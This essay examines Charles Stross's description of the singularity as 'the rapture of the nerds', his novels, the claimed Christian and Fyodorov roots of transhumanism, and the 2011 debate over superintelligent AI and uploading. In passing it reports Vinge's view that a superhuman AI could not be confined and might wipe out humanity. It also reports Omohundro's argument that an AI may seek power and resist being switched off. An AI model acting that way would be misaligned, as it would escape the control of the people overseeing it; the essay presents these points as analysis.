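# Charles Stross's critique of the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds"

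## The phrase, the beliefs it mocks and the 2012 novel

Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer, calls the hope for a technological singularity "the rapture of the nerds". The singularity is a predicted point at which technology changes so fast that nobody can foresee life afterwards. Stross argues that belief in it retells the Christian story of the end of the world in technical terms, and he also thinks a singularity is unlikely.

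Stross knows the people he mocks. He joined one of their email lists in 1991, built a novel out of ideas he found there, and only gradually came to object to their beliefs. He set out his objection in a 2011 essay, though much of it had already appeared in his fiction. The beliefs he mocks differ from one another more than the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" suggests.

### Singularity, uploading and the Extropians

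In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graph runs off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor who also wrote science fiction, applied the word to technology in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He suggested that computers might "wake up", that large networks might do so together with their users, that people and machines might become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman, or that biologists might improve the brain itself. Smarter minds would then make faster progress, including at building still smarter minds, so each round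 would take less time than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the same loop in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion".

Little in Vinge's paper reads like a promise of heaven. He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result and suspected it might not be the worst. He argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined for long, and admitted he would rather watch from a thousand years away than from twenty. He also said that if he were wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up. Even his best case made him uneasy. People might live as long as the universe, but a mind that stayed the same size would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, and one that kept growing might lose all fellow-feeling with the person it started as.

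A more hopeful idea was mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs there. Its best-known advocate was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a public discussion on an online forum, the host, Jon Lebkowsky, raised the usual objection that even a faithful copy does not preserve the original. Stross then recommended Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) as the best treatment of how a singularity might come about, and said it contained a plausible thought experiment on uploading.

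Moravec went much further in his next book, *Robot*, which Williams (1999) summarised in *On our way to the technorapture*. In Moravec's account, machines push people out of every job, robotic companies and altered humans leave the Earth, and eventually only vast "Minds" remain. They think about the past rarely and briefly, but this is enough to replay all of human history in detail. Moravec thought our present is far more likely to be one of these replays than the original.

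Transhumanism is the broader view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The Extropians were a mostly libertarian transhumanist movement around Max More and Natasha Vita-More, who published the magazine *Extropy*. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, and well-known people behind the movement included Moravec, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. The email list Stross joined was either the Extropians' own or an early successor.

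The Extropians did not all want the same future. Williams listed uploading among their hopes, but Lebkowsky recalled on The WELL that More, over wine one evening, had distinguished singularity thinking from his own aim of improving and extending the human being. Lebkowsky took this to mean that Extropians would not want to leave the body behind. A person can therefore be a transhumanist without accepting singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is likely and that people should prepare for it or help bring it about.

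Most people met these ideas through Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* emphasizes the hope in them. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the book forecasts that humans will become immortal, spread intelligence through the universe and eventually merge into God. Kurzweil wrote that people alive at the time would "live as long as we want". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) compares that claim with his record of predictions. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which seems not to have happened. In 2024 he said that from 2029 diligent people would gain back at least a year of life expectancy for every year they lived. A press report quoted in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is the Singularity the Elite Geeks Version of the Rapture* says he intends to bring back the dead, including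 his father. Stross's joke fits Kurzweil very well but fits Vinge rather badly.

### Where the phrase came from

In some Protestant teaching, the rapture is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven. Williams describes its place in American life in the 1990s, when it appeared on framed prints, laminated place mats, and a bumper sticker warning that when the day comes "this car will be driverless". The preacher Harold Camping predicted it for 21 May 2011. The day before, First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011) complained that people were joking about Camping while *Time* and the *New York Times* covered the singularity respectfully. Calling the singularity a rapture makes the same complaint by suggesting that clever secular people are waiting for the same rescue, but from computers.

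The earliest printed use that anyone cites is in *The Cassini Division*, a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod published in London in 1998. A character dismisses the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", with "for" where everyone now writes "of". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the line in that form, as does Shalizi (1999) in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

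Who coined the phrase is less clear. Pawel Frelik says in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* that MacLeod used it first. Doctorow, Stross's co-author, wrote in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004) that the two of them "nicked" their title from MacLeod. Stross also credited MacLeod in a *Guardian* interview quoted in the blog post *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008). Four years later, however, he told readers on The WELL that MacLeod "says he acquired" the phrase elsewhere. Stross could not remember where, but offered to ask him.

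The first known printing of the phrase can safely be dated to 1998, but its inventor remains unknown. The joke may well have started among the Extropians it mocks, though nobody has shown that it did. Williams reported in June 1999 that Extropians themselves joked about "the technorapture", and Stross first came across MacLeod on the Extropian list.

Stross has also changed the phrase's target. In 2008 he complained that other novelists had made the singularity "a substitute for magic pixie dust that could do anything". In *The 21st century*, a set of questions and answers about the coming decades, he used the phrase to criticize the prediction that a singularity will happen, and his answer to the question about the singularity begins "Forget it".

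### *Accelerando*

Fiction can record what a well-informed writer found believable at a given time, though it cannot show that a forecast is wrong. Stross has offered two of his books as such a record. He told readers on The WELL that he wrote *Accelerando* between 1998 and 2004 and *The Rapture of the Nerds* between 2003 and 2011, and that anyone who read them in that order could follow his change of mind.

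Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) collects linked stories in three parts, titled "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". Takeoff is the rise from human-level AI to something far more able. The book opens in the 2010s with Manfred Macx, an entrepreneur. According to Kirkus Reviews, he reinvents economics as he goes while his ex-wife, an accountant, pursues him round the world for back taxes.

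During the book the solar system becomes a "matrioshka brain". Stross explains that this means taking apart most of the planets and turning them into a swarm of small computers in nested layers around the sun, with the inner layers running on sunlight and the outer ones on the heat that the inner ones give off. Robert Bradbury developed the design in the 1990s from an earlier speculation that the Extropian list had enjoyed discussing. The characters watch this from outside and, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes, stay recognisably human through every copying and rebirth.

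Stross supplied a standard joke against the singularity, but he also wrote one of the more detailed depictions of it in *Accelerando*. He later called the book a "non-cynical look at a singularity", and some readers who think seriously about advanced AI have treated it as a usable scenario. The post *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* uses it to argue against people who talk about a slow take-off but picture only the early part that humans can still follow.

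### *The Rapture of the Nerds*

The second book began as a game between Stross and Cory Doctorow, a novelist and blogger he had not yet met. Stross emailed Doctorow a stub he had never managed to use, the first thousand words of a story about a man who wakes in a bathtub after a wild posthuman party. Doctorow edited it, added to it and sent it back. They continued in pieces of roughly 300 to 2,500 words, each editing everything the other wrote, until they had a novella called "Jury Service". A magazine editor then asked for a sequel, which became "Appeals Court". Later their publisher wanted a whole book, and the two discussed at length where the story should go before they wrote its second half. Tor published the novel in September 2012, and Stross and Doctorow also released the text free online.

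This history affects how far the two books are evidence of a change of mind. By Stross's dates, the first novella was under way before *Accelerando* was finished. He has also said that he and Doctorow did not plan "Jury Service" as a critique of anyone. Any criticism they intended from the outset must therefore be in the later part of the novel, where its most pointed passages are.

The story takes place in the first century after the singularity. About a billion people still live on Earth. The rest have uploaded themselves into "the cloud", a matrioshka brain that has consumed the moons and other planets. The cloud occasionally sends Earth plans for inventions that could wreck whole industries and cultures, and tech juries of randomly chosen humans decide which ones to release. Huw Jones is a Welsh potter who has removed the electricity from his house and has not forgiven his parents for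 uploading. He gets the jury summons he has been hoping for, travels to Libya, and picks up an infection that makes him the mouthpiece of an alien ambassador.

From there Huw goes to North America, where an ant colony has taken the Atlantic coast and the remaining Christians, whom Lebkowsky calls "feral", count the ants as further proof that the end is near. He then becomes a reluctant witness in the cloud, at a hearing on whether to demolish the Earth for computing material. Soon afterwards he is humanity's advocate before a galactic authority that destroys species it considers greedy. Huw changes from a man to a woman and back during the novel, and the pronouns change too.

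In Doctorow and Stross's *Rapture of the Nerds*, the passage closest to Stross's later argument comes when two of the American Christians, Sam and Doc, waylay Huw inside the cloud. They have uploaded too, on the orders of a Prophet, and Doc explains that believers must make themselves immortal, resurrect everyone who has ever lived, simulate everyone who might have lived, and settle space. Huw already knows these ideas, described in the novel as "the religious wellspring of the whole extropian transhumanist shtick". The name she is trying to remember is "Federov", meaning Nikolai Fyodorov, the nineteenth-century Russian who made raising the dead a task for humanity.

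The scene works because a fundamentalist can recite a transhumanist's wish list and change almost nothing except the reason for it. It is weaker as evidence, because Doctorow and Stross wrote both sides of the exchange. They also invented Sam and Doc's faith, which is half Book of Revelation and half Ayn Rand, the Russian-born American novelist who preached self-interest and whom Doc calls "Saint Ayn". Huw's account of the links between Fyodorov, the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Rand is not reliable history either, since she is bluffing her captors in the hope that they will let her go.

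A little later Huw, the novel's sceptic, undermines her own objections to the singularity while waiting for the trial in a simulated luxury hotel. She orders a bath of champagne and finds it hot, flat and sticky, just as real champagne would be. She realises that her quarrel with the singularity "has never been existential", and that for decades she has passed off her dislike of the cloud's terrible taste as philosophy. She then turns on the television, which tunes its programmes by testing them on captive copies of her. Each press of the button creates and deletes great numbers of Huws, yet she watches for a hundred subjective years without much minding.

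That is perhaps the most serious moral objection in the book to a world of uploaded minds, but the character best placed to make it shrugs it off. By the end of the trial this character, who was a woman and is now a man, has decided that the uploaded deserve the same respect as anyone else. A writer who only wanted to discredit the believers would be unlikely to have the main skeptic join their side.

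At the trial Huw discovers that he can call up anyone who has ever lived, which the authors call "Federov's rapture". He resurrects Rand more or less by accident. She knows that she has died, objects to being brought back without her consent, and asks for a cigarette. Huw tells her he is busy clearing up a mess her followers left behind and sends her to the kitchen. Raising the dead is the creed's oldest hope, but here it leaves Huw with an angry guest he realises he cannot switch off, because that would be murder.

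### What the satire can show

Doctorow and Stross disagreed about how harshly to treat the singularity. Doctorow described the book's attitude on The WELL as "a kind of measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and said that parts of the singularity story excite him as much as they do its keenest promoters. He was still enthusiastic about transcendence through technology, but had come to see that his enthusiasm had a religious side and was embarrassed at not having noticed sooner. Stross was less enthusiastic but not hostile. He thought it would be "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded to "AI heaven" tomorrow, and described himself as "a skeptic, not a hater".

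Reviewers mostly enjoyed the jokes but disagreed about whether the novel offered anything more. In Reason's *Mike Godwin on The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), Godwin called it a "cask-strength" comedy and told the authors he loved it. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, found stereotypes in the episodes where Huw is a woman. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Frelik thought the novel was often funny but warned that it "has little else to offer" because its relentlessly absurd tone makes even its serious ideas hard to accept.

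The scholar Beth Singler takes the religious comedy more seriously. She reads fiction of this kind as treating religion as a vestige in a purified humanity, kept as parody to warn present-day readers of dangers they still face. She also argues that the singularity is itself an object of belief, drawing on both novels and her own fieldwork. The fieldwork is much stronger evidence because it concerns what actual people believe.

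Stross said on The WELL that humour makes people re-examine their beliefs, and that if nobody may laugh at an ideological position there is "probably something badly wrong with it". This is a reasonable test, but the Extropians do rather well on it, since they were joking about the technorapture before he and Doctorow started writing the novel.

The book is at its best on how believers behave. In the epilogue Huw is home again, and "cloud-botherers" are going door to door like missionaries, urging people to upload. His partner Bonnie, who favours uploading herself, invites one in for tea and argues her out of it. The woman then sets off to campaign against uploading, and Bonnie concludes that some people need a cause. But the cloud-botherers are telling the truth, because in this world the cloud exists, uploading works, and the people who moved there are still people, as far as Huw can finally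 tell.

R. U. Sirius, a writer who took part in the discussion, had expected something "a bit more savage". Stross replied that it is hard to "savagely critique today's dreamers" in a setting where their dreams have already come true, and that by the time he and Doctorow were considering such a critique, they were committed to what they had already written. He thought a serious novel against transhumanism was still possible, but it "wouldn't look much like Nerds". By then, his own doubts had led him to research where these beliefs came from.

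## The comparison with Christianity

Stross makes two claims about Christianity and tends to conflate them. The first is that singularitarian belief has the same structure as Christian belief about the end of the world. The second is that it developed from Christianity through the work of Nikolai Fyodorov, a librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow. Either claim could be true without the other, because similar beliefs can arise independently and an idea can change so much in a century that it no longer resembles its source.

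Stross noticed the resemblance to Christianity before he looked for a historical link. When a participant on The WELL asked in 2012 which ideas had made him rethink his assumptions, he described an "uneasy realization", which had crept up on him over years, that the Extropian outlook and the singularity that went with it were "*structurally* isomorphic with millenarian christianity (minus the personality cult of Jesus)". In mathematics, two things are isomorphic if their parts match one to one. Millenarian Christians expect God to sweep away the present world soon and put a perfect one in its place. Stross then "went digging" and found what he considers the actual Christian roots of the creed. Someone who searches for a historical link because two beliefs look alike is likely to find one, so the claim of resemblance and the claim of descent each need their own evidence.

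### The likeness

Doctorow had already made much the same comparison in *Locus* in 2007, where he called the singularity "the progressive apocalypse". Stross called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" in his December 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future*. To explain what he meant by structure, he reminded his audience of design patterns, the templates that programmers reuse from one piece of software to the next. He said that anyone who treats the singularity as a story and finds the many places where "and then a miracle happens" would fit will soon see that its tellers have reinvented Christianity.

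He did not list those places. Over the years he has drawn some of the parallels in passing, and others are easy to add.

| Element | Christian version | Singularitarian version | Does Stross draw the parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break in history | God ends the present age | Machine intelligence takes off and nobody can foresee what follows | Yes, when he calls the ideas "apocalyptic" |
| A godlike power | God | A superhuman AI | Only by his joke about miracles |
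| Life after death | The soul lives on in heaven | A copy of the mind runs in a computer | Yes, when he talks of "AI heaven" |
| The dead restored | The general resurrection | Future technology rebuilds the dead | Yes, through Fyodorov |
| A saved group | The faithful | People who upload, or who live long enough | Only by the word "rapture" |

Kurzweil's views match most of this table. Vinge's match only the break in history and the godlike power, since he thought the new minds might kill everyone. The saved group is the weakest parallel, because uploading, if it worked, would work equally well on people who had never believed in it.

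The two stories also differ in who improves the world. In the Christian story, people spoil the world and God repairs it. In the idea of progress, as Doctorow pointed out in Locus, each generation improves on what it inherited, so that humanity is "falling in reverse". A believer in progress can point to past improvements as evidence, though they do not show that progress must end in a singularity. Stross's joke about miracles is a complaint that parts of the mechanism are missing, which engineers can sometimes supply.

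Christians and believers in the singularity also differ in how long they can wait. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay comparing Russian and modern ideas about the far future, suggests that a Christian could accept another ten thousand years before the end, while a space enthusiast would despair on hearing that the singularity was very far off. That is true of Christianity as a whole but less true of its millenarians, who have often set dates for the end, as Harold Camping did.

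Stross conceded that the pattern is not especially Christian. He had said on The WELL that under "the extropian rug" lay Christian apocalyptic ideas from the first century. Another participant, Rob Myers, asked whether the ideas began with Christianity or were just familiar from it. Stross answered that they were older and had circulated among Jewish sects in Judaea, especially after the Romans destroyed the Second Temple. He added that he would be "startled" if they had no earlier or non-Jewish sources. If so, every later version may descend from a very old original, or people who fear death and dislike the world as it is may keep inventing the same story.

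People still make the comparison, and now apply it more widely. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres describes the quarrel between those who want to speed AI up and those who fear it will end the world as a family dispute among people "who share most everything else". Torres may be right about the shared assumptions, but a religious pattern that fits both people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction is loose enough to fit a great many beliefs.

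Most of these believers reject religion, so the resemblance to Christianity still needs explaining. The sociologist Max Weber argued that science drives magic out of people's worldview, which is why The Immanent Frame's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026) calls the rise of "techno-religion" in Silicon Valley "counterintuitive". In the 2017 talk, Stross argued that transhumanists are mostly outspoken atheists who "can't quite escape" the history of the civilisation that produced them. That would account for a general Christian influence, but in 2011 he had named a particular intellectual ancestor.

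### Fyodorov's common task

Nikolai Fyodorov worked at the Rumiantsev Library in Moscow and published nothing in his lifetime. A follower quoted in New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* recalled that he did without a bed or even a pillow. After Fyodorov died in 1903, two disciples printed his doctrine under the title *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. The historian Siddiqi (2016) sets out this doctrine in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*.

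Fyodorov's common task was to raise the dead. He saw Christianity as above all a religion of resurrection and thought people had a duty to imitate Christ by physically raising the dead themselves, with the help of science. He believed no social evil could end while death remained. The living would have to collect the scattered particles of dead bodies and put them back together. Some particles had drifted off the Earth, so the search would extend to the Moon, the planets and the stars. The resurrected would need somewhere to live, so they would settle the universe. In preparation, humanity should learn to control the weather and steer the Earth like a ship.

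Stross's post "Federov's Rapture" appeared at the start of July 2011. The extract in Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* includes a passage Stross quoted on why Fyodorov thought remembering the dead was not enough. In Fyodorov's view, one citizen or comrade can replace another, but nobody can replace a lost relative, and a memory is not the person. He thought that loving one's forefathers means grieving their deaths, and that this grief requires "the literal raising of the dead". Kurzweil, who hopes to bring back his father, is closer to Fyodorov on this point than to any preacher of the rapture.

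The title of Stross's post is misleading, because God carries out the rapture and takes only believers. Fyodorov wanted human beings to resurrect everyone who had died. As The Latecomer puts it, "nobody is allowed to remain dead". To the extent that Fyodorov is the ancestor of transhumanism, "the rapture of the nerds" describes it poorly.

### Did the idea travel?

Stross called Fyodorov's writings "one of the taproots of Extropian thought" in 2011, and he later suggested how they might have reached the Extropians. In the 2017 talk, the link was Fyodorov's "disciple" Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation, the basic mathematics of space flight. In December 2023, Stross pointed to science fiction in a Scientific American article criticizing technology billionaires for trying to build the stories they read when young. He described Russian Cosmism as the "stepchild" of Fyodorov's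 theology and said it pervades the genre's stories about space colonies, immortality, uploading and the singularity. Through science fiction, he argued, Cosmism gave the billionaires "a secular quasi-religion with an implied destiny".

Fyodorov had less influence in Russia than this route implies. His disciples printed 480 copies of his first volume and gave them away to a small circle of interested intellectuals. Tolstoy and Dostoyevsky knew of his ideas and admired them, but Siddiqi finds that his legacy was otherwise "rather limited". A few devotees kept his work alive in the 1920s, but no one else who hoped for immortality in those years cited him as a direct influence, including the Biocosmists, a group of anarchist artists who promised to resurrect Lenin.

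Tsiolkovsky is the most promising link. His writing about settling space often recalls Fyodorov, whom he may have met as a teenager. The Latecomer calls him Fyodorov's student but also reports Tsiolkovsky's own statement that the two never talked about space travel.

According to The Space Review, Stross has also told interviewers that the Soviet space programme owed its underpinnings to Cosmism. Siddiqi grants that Fyodorov called for migration into space and that Tsiolkovsky's mysticism was real, but he objects to historians who treat a later writer's resemblance to Fyodorov as proof of influence. The men who built the rockets named other sources. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, said that a popular science book by Yakov Perelman had set him on the right path, and Siddiqi finds no evidence connecting Perelman with Fyodorov.

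None of this rules out that cosmist ideas later reached California, which Siddiqi did not study. An Extropian in 1991 could have read about Fyodorov in English, since George Young had published an introduction to him in 1979, but this would have been unusual. According to e-flux, translations of Fyodorov's own work appeared in the 1990s, and Cosmism remained a niche topic until the end of the 2000s. Even Genovese, who argues that cosmist ideas motivate much of technological capitalism today, says that only a handful of Western scholars study them. In his 2023 article, Stross does not name any Extropian who had read Fyodorov, or any story that spread the doctrine outside Russia.

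Parallel invention is a simpler explanation for the overlap. In his summary of Fyodorov, Stross writes that immortality and resurrection for all would "quite obviously" overcrowd the world, and that Fyodorov therefore advocated settling the oceans and space. Anyone who sets out to abolish death will face the same problem and may well reach the same answer. Even in Russia, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky shared Fyodorov's ambition to master nature, though Siddiqi thinks Vernadsky had probably never heard of him.

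A critic of transhumanism in The New Atlantis reached a similar view soon after the 2011 post. He was "more cautious than Stross" about influence but thought the similarities were worth studying. He added a similarity with Joris-Karl Huysmans's 1884 novel *À rebours*, whose hero declares that nature has had her day and that human artifice should replace her. The critic doubted that any leading transhumanist had drawn on the book.

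As Stross says, science fiction can carry religious ideas to people who are not looking for them. The blogger at Futurismic, for example, thought his interest in the singularity probably came from Julian May's *Galactic Milieu* novels, which reuse the "Omega Point" of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who believed evolution was converging on God. In this case, Christian theology led to singularitarianism through popular novels rather than through Fyodorov. Stross's own fiction may have had a similar effect. *There and Back Again*, a religious studies article, lists *Accelerando* among the books that encourage belief in the singularity and in immortality by uploading.

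In a 2025 interview with AFP, Stross gave an explanation that doesn't depend on Russian influence. He said that the cluster of beliefs around transhumanism arises when bright "former Christians" with an interest in technology "reinvent religion", and that Christianity is a template for faiths that combine ideas from many sources. This is more plausible than the Fyodorov story, but it depends on how many of these people grew up as Christians, and he gave no numbers. Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru offer a competing explanation, tracing the same beliefs to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. The beliefs could have several origins, but each additional one makes it harder to argue that they are essentially Christian.

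### Kurzweil and the Extropian list

Stross's argument is stronger in Kurzweil's case. His 2017 talk treated Kurzweil as the chief promoter of "the whole wish list of transhumanist aspirations", such as self-improving AI and uploading. He told AFP that Kurzweil had "strip-mined" the conversations on the Extropian list for his books predicting the singularity.

This is also a claim about descent, but it covers only a few years and a single email list, of which Stross was a member. It is plausible, but it rests on his recollection, and he has not matched passages from Kurzweil's books with messages on the list. Stross uses "strip-mined" to accuse Kurzweil of taking other people's ideas in bulk, but that would not make the ideas wrong or religious. Stross also took many of the ideas in *Accelerando* from the list.

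### What would follow

Stross ended the 2011 post by asking whether transhumanism was a rational secular theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity". He left readers to decide whether this should "affect our evaluation of its validity" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2011).

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people took the singularity seriously, rejected the comparison as an argument against it. jfm (2011), in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, suspected that the post was no more than "guilt-by-association". JoshuaZ, a commenter less sympathetic to transhumanism than most of the forum, agreed that the history was interesting but the argument was not. Judging a claim by its origins instead of by the reasons for it is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

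Another commenter, fubarobfusco, parodied the reasoning by arguing that anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is antisemitic. In the parody, the Enlightenment developed ideas from the Protestant Reformation, such as the individual's competence to judge moral questions, and Martin Luther, who began the Reformation, published vicious attacks on Jews. The conclusion is absurd even though the history is defensible. Under the article in The New Atlantis, J. Hughes remarked that Russian religious ideas had also inspired parts of the mathematics of infinity, which is no reason to doubt the theorems.

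Normal_Anomaly, also on LessWrong, allowed that Fyodorov's religion would matter, but only if modern transhumanists shared some of his mistaken beliefs, apart from transhumanism itself. One candidate is the belief, which Stross attributes to Fyodorov, that evolution has a purpose and humanity is on its way to perfection. Someone who expects a singularity because history must be heading somewhere has made the same mistake, wherever they picked it up, and Stross's phrase "implied destiny" is a fair criticism of them. It doesn't apply to someone who expects a singularity because computers keep improving.

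A reader then posted to the thread a summary of a paper by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, who argued that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who rest a belief on faith instead of reason. Normal_Anomaly replied that a fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary, whereas most singularitarians think they need evidence and have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". This is a good answer to the charge of fideism, but it does not show that their belief depends on the evidence, since people can sincerely cite reasons for something they would have believed anyway.

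A debunking argument starts from the cause of a belief and concludes that the belief is unfounded. It works only if the person would hold the belief whatever the evidence. A thermometer stuck at twenty degrees is no guide to the weather, even on days when it happens to be right. In the same way, if people expect a singularity only because they are afraid to die, their confidence is not evidence for or against one.

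Stross has the beginnings of such a premise. He told readers on The WELL that religious beliefs are errors that arise from cognitive biases and from "theory of mind", the human habit of attributing thoughts and intentions to others. If the same biases produce belief in the singularity, the debunking argument works, but the likeness to Christianity alone cannot show that they do. The evidence from believers is mixed. Vinge said in advance what would prove him wrong. Stross was steeped in these ideas and changed his mind. Kurzweil looks more resistant, since he made a new forecast of rejuvenation after an earlier one that seems to have failed.

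The LessWrong commenters did give origins some weight. One of them dismissed Selmer Bringsjord as "a complete joke" because he had once used soap films to argue for an answer to a famous open problem in computer science, and Normal_Anomaly accepted this as some evidence against Bringsjord's credibility. That is reasonable when a reader cannot check an argument and has to rely on the person making it. For the same reason, someone new to AI has some excuse for being wary of a forecast of eternal life, at least until they have looked at the reasons for it.

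Richard Kennaway, another commenter, complained that Stross had not said whether he thought transhumanism was bunk, and called the post a "comment hook", written to start a conversation. By 2017 Stross was willing to take a position, saying that "if it looks like a religion, it's probably a religion." He added that he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming any time soon, which is a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the comparison with Christianity.

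## The 2011 arguments that a singularity is unlikely, and the record since

Stross gave his technical reasons for doubt in "Three arguments against the singularity", which he published on his blog, *Charlie's Diary*, about a week before he wrote about Fyodorov. He wanted to correct readers of *Accelerando* who kept emailing him on the assumption that he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". His short answer was "Santa Claus doesn't exist." Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* drew attention to the essay on 22 June 2011, and CodeProject reproduces it in full.

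His long answer was more careful and offered guesses about what is likely. He admitted that he couldn't prove that a hard take-off won't happen, that uploading won't work, or that we aren't living in a simulation, because he would have to prove that something very complex is impossible when nobody has really attempted it.

### The argument about AI

His case against superintelligent AI runs roughly as follows.

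1. On Vinge's account, people would reach superintelligent AI in steps, by way of human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence emerges from the human body, and it survived evolution because it helped our ancestors to survive.
3. What helped a primate survive is of little use to a machine, or to people who want work out of one. They will leave out sleep, laziness, unstable moods and "motivations of its own".
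4. So human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and superintelligent AI is unlikely too.

Stross did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination, a robot housekeeper that watched sport all day, or an abandoned software project that sued him for financial support.

The argument covers only one of Vinge's routes to a singularity and leaves out merging people with machines. In a summary published by IEET, a site for writing on emerging technologies, the author proposed merging human and artificial intelligence and said both sides of the 2011 debate had missed this possibility.

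A more serious problem is that "human-equivalent" can mean either "like a human" or "as capable as a human". Stross gives good reasons why nobody would pay for a machine that sulks and sleeps, but they don't show that a machine without those habits must be less able, and a worker that never sleeps would probably be a better product. Several readers complained that he had confused intelligence with consciousness, since a system could be extremely good at reaching goals without any human feelings. One commenter on the essay noted that people had once thought driving and chess would need a conscious mind, and that computers had since managed half the list with "no consciousness required".

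Michael Anissimov, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had argued with Stross before 2011. In Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009), he says that people can engineer and enhance intelligence, and that early forms of the technology already exist. In 2011 he added that engineers had not needed to copy a bird to fly. Alex Knapp, a technology writer for Forbes, took Stross's side. According to Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*, Knapp thought that nobody could work around human thought while so much of it remained unknown, and that apes, octopuses and parrots are intelligent in ways that differ in kind from ours. He called Anissimov's view "magical thinking" and later apologised for the phrase. Knapp's animal examples support Anissimov's case at least as much as Stross's, because they show that intelligence comes in more than one design. But Anissimov's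 bird example shows only that copying is sometimes unnecessary, not how long it takes to find another way.

### Who would build it, and whom it would serve

Stross also expected ethics to get in the way. If a program is conscious, switching it off might be murder, and breeding generations of programs towards consciousness might be genocide. He called these questions "huge show-stoppers" and thought society might restrict such research as tightly as it does destructive research on human embryos.

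Anissimov answered, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it", in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *revolution within reason*, and wrote that if one country shut the researchers down, they would move to another. The New Atlantis critic saw this as "crusading totalitarianism". The tone is alarming, but Anissimov had found a real gap in Stross's argument. Stross based his prediction on what most people want, and a few determined builders with enough money can make such a prediction wrong. A reader of the blog said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build such a machine tomorrow regardless of the consequences.

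The essay's most original argument builds on an idea from Karl Schroeder, another science fiction writer, which Stross also used in his novel *Rule 34*. In this view, consciousness is a way of modelling the inner states of a body. The body is usually one's own, but some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object. If the self can move like that, engineers might build an AI whose sense of self is centred on its user. It would perceive the user's needs as its own and have no competing needs. Stross thought such an AI would be no more likely to turn on its user deliberately than you or I are to shoot ourselves, and no more likely to make itself smarter than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle". He granted that it might harm its user by accident.

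People sometimes harm themselves, and an AI devoted to one person might be dangerous to everybody else. The comparison with a hand also assumes that only a creature with ambitions of its own would want to become more capable, which Stross's critics denied. A system will usually achieve its goals better with more intelligence, more resources and nobody able to switch it off, so it may seek all of these on its user's behalf. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had developed this objection in a paper on "basic AI drives". It is the most damaging objection to Stross's argument because it applies even if the AI is as obedient as he proposed.

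### Uploading and the simulation argument

Stross thought uploading "not obviously impossible", but he expected a religious war over it. He explained in the comments that some believers would say the soul belongs to God and cannot go into a box, so the uploaded person is a zombie. Others might accept that the soul had gone into the machine but protest that it was trapped there, cut off from its creator. If uploading instead showed that the wiring of the brain is all there is, believers would have to accept that their dead relatives had ceased to exist.

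Readers thought Stross underestimated how well theology adapts. One who believed in an immortal soul replied that Christians had long discussed intelligent beings without souls, such as dwarfs, and would cope with uploading. Others observed that some of the countries most likely to develop the technology are not very religious. Even a holy war would hinder the spread of uploading without showing that it can't work.

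Stross's other objection is that our minds evolved in bodies, and the hardest part of uploading might be the body and its surroundings. He quoted Moravec, who had compared a human mind in a world of pure data to somebody in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. The biologist Athena Andreadis, whom Futurismic also quotes, pointed out that much of the brain processes signals from the body. Without them it can misjudge to the point of hallucination, as when people feel pain in a limb they have lost. The obvious reply is that anybody able to simulate a brain could simulate a body too. Stross half accepts this when he predicts that uploaded people would return to "simulations indistinguishable from" the real world.

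The novelist Ramez Naam made a stronger case about the brain itself in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a guest post for Stross's blog. He believes that uploading is possible but doubts that early versions would be accurate. Simulations at the time left out the receptors that antidepressants and alcohol act on, as well as glial cells, which outnumber neurons and also contribute to thought. The only scans detailed enough to show every connection required slicing up the brain, which kills the patient. Naam's doubts don't depend on beliefs about the soul and could be settled by experiment.

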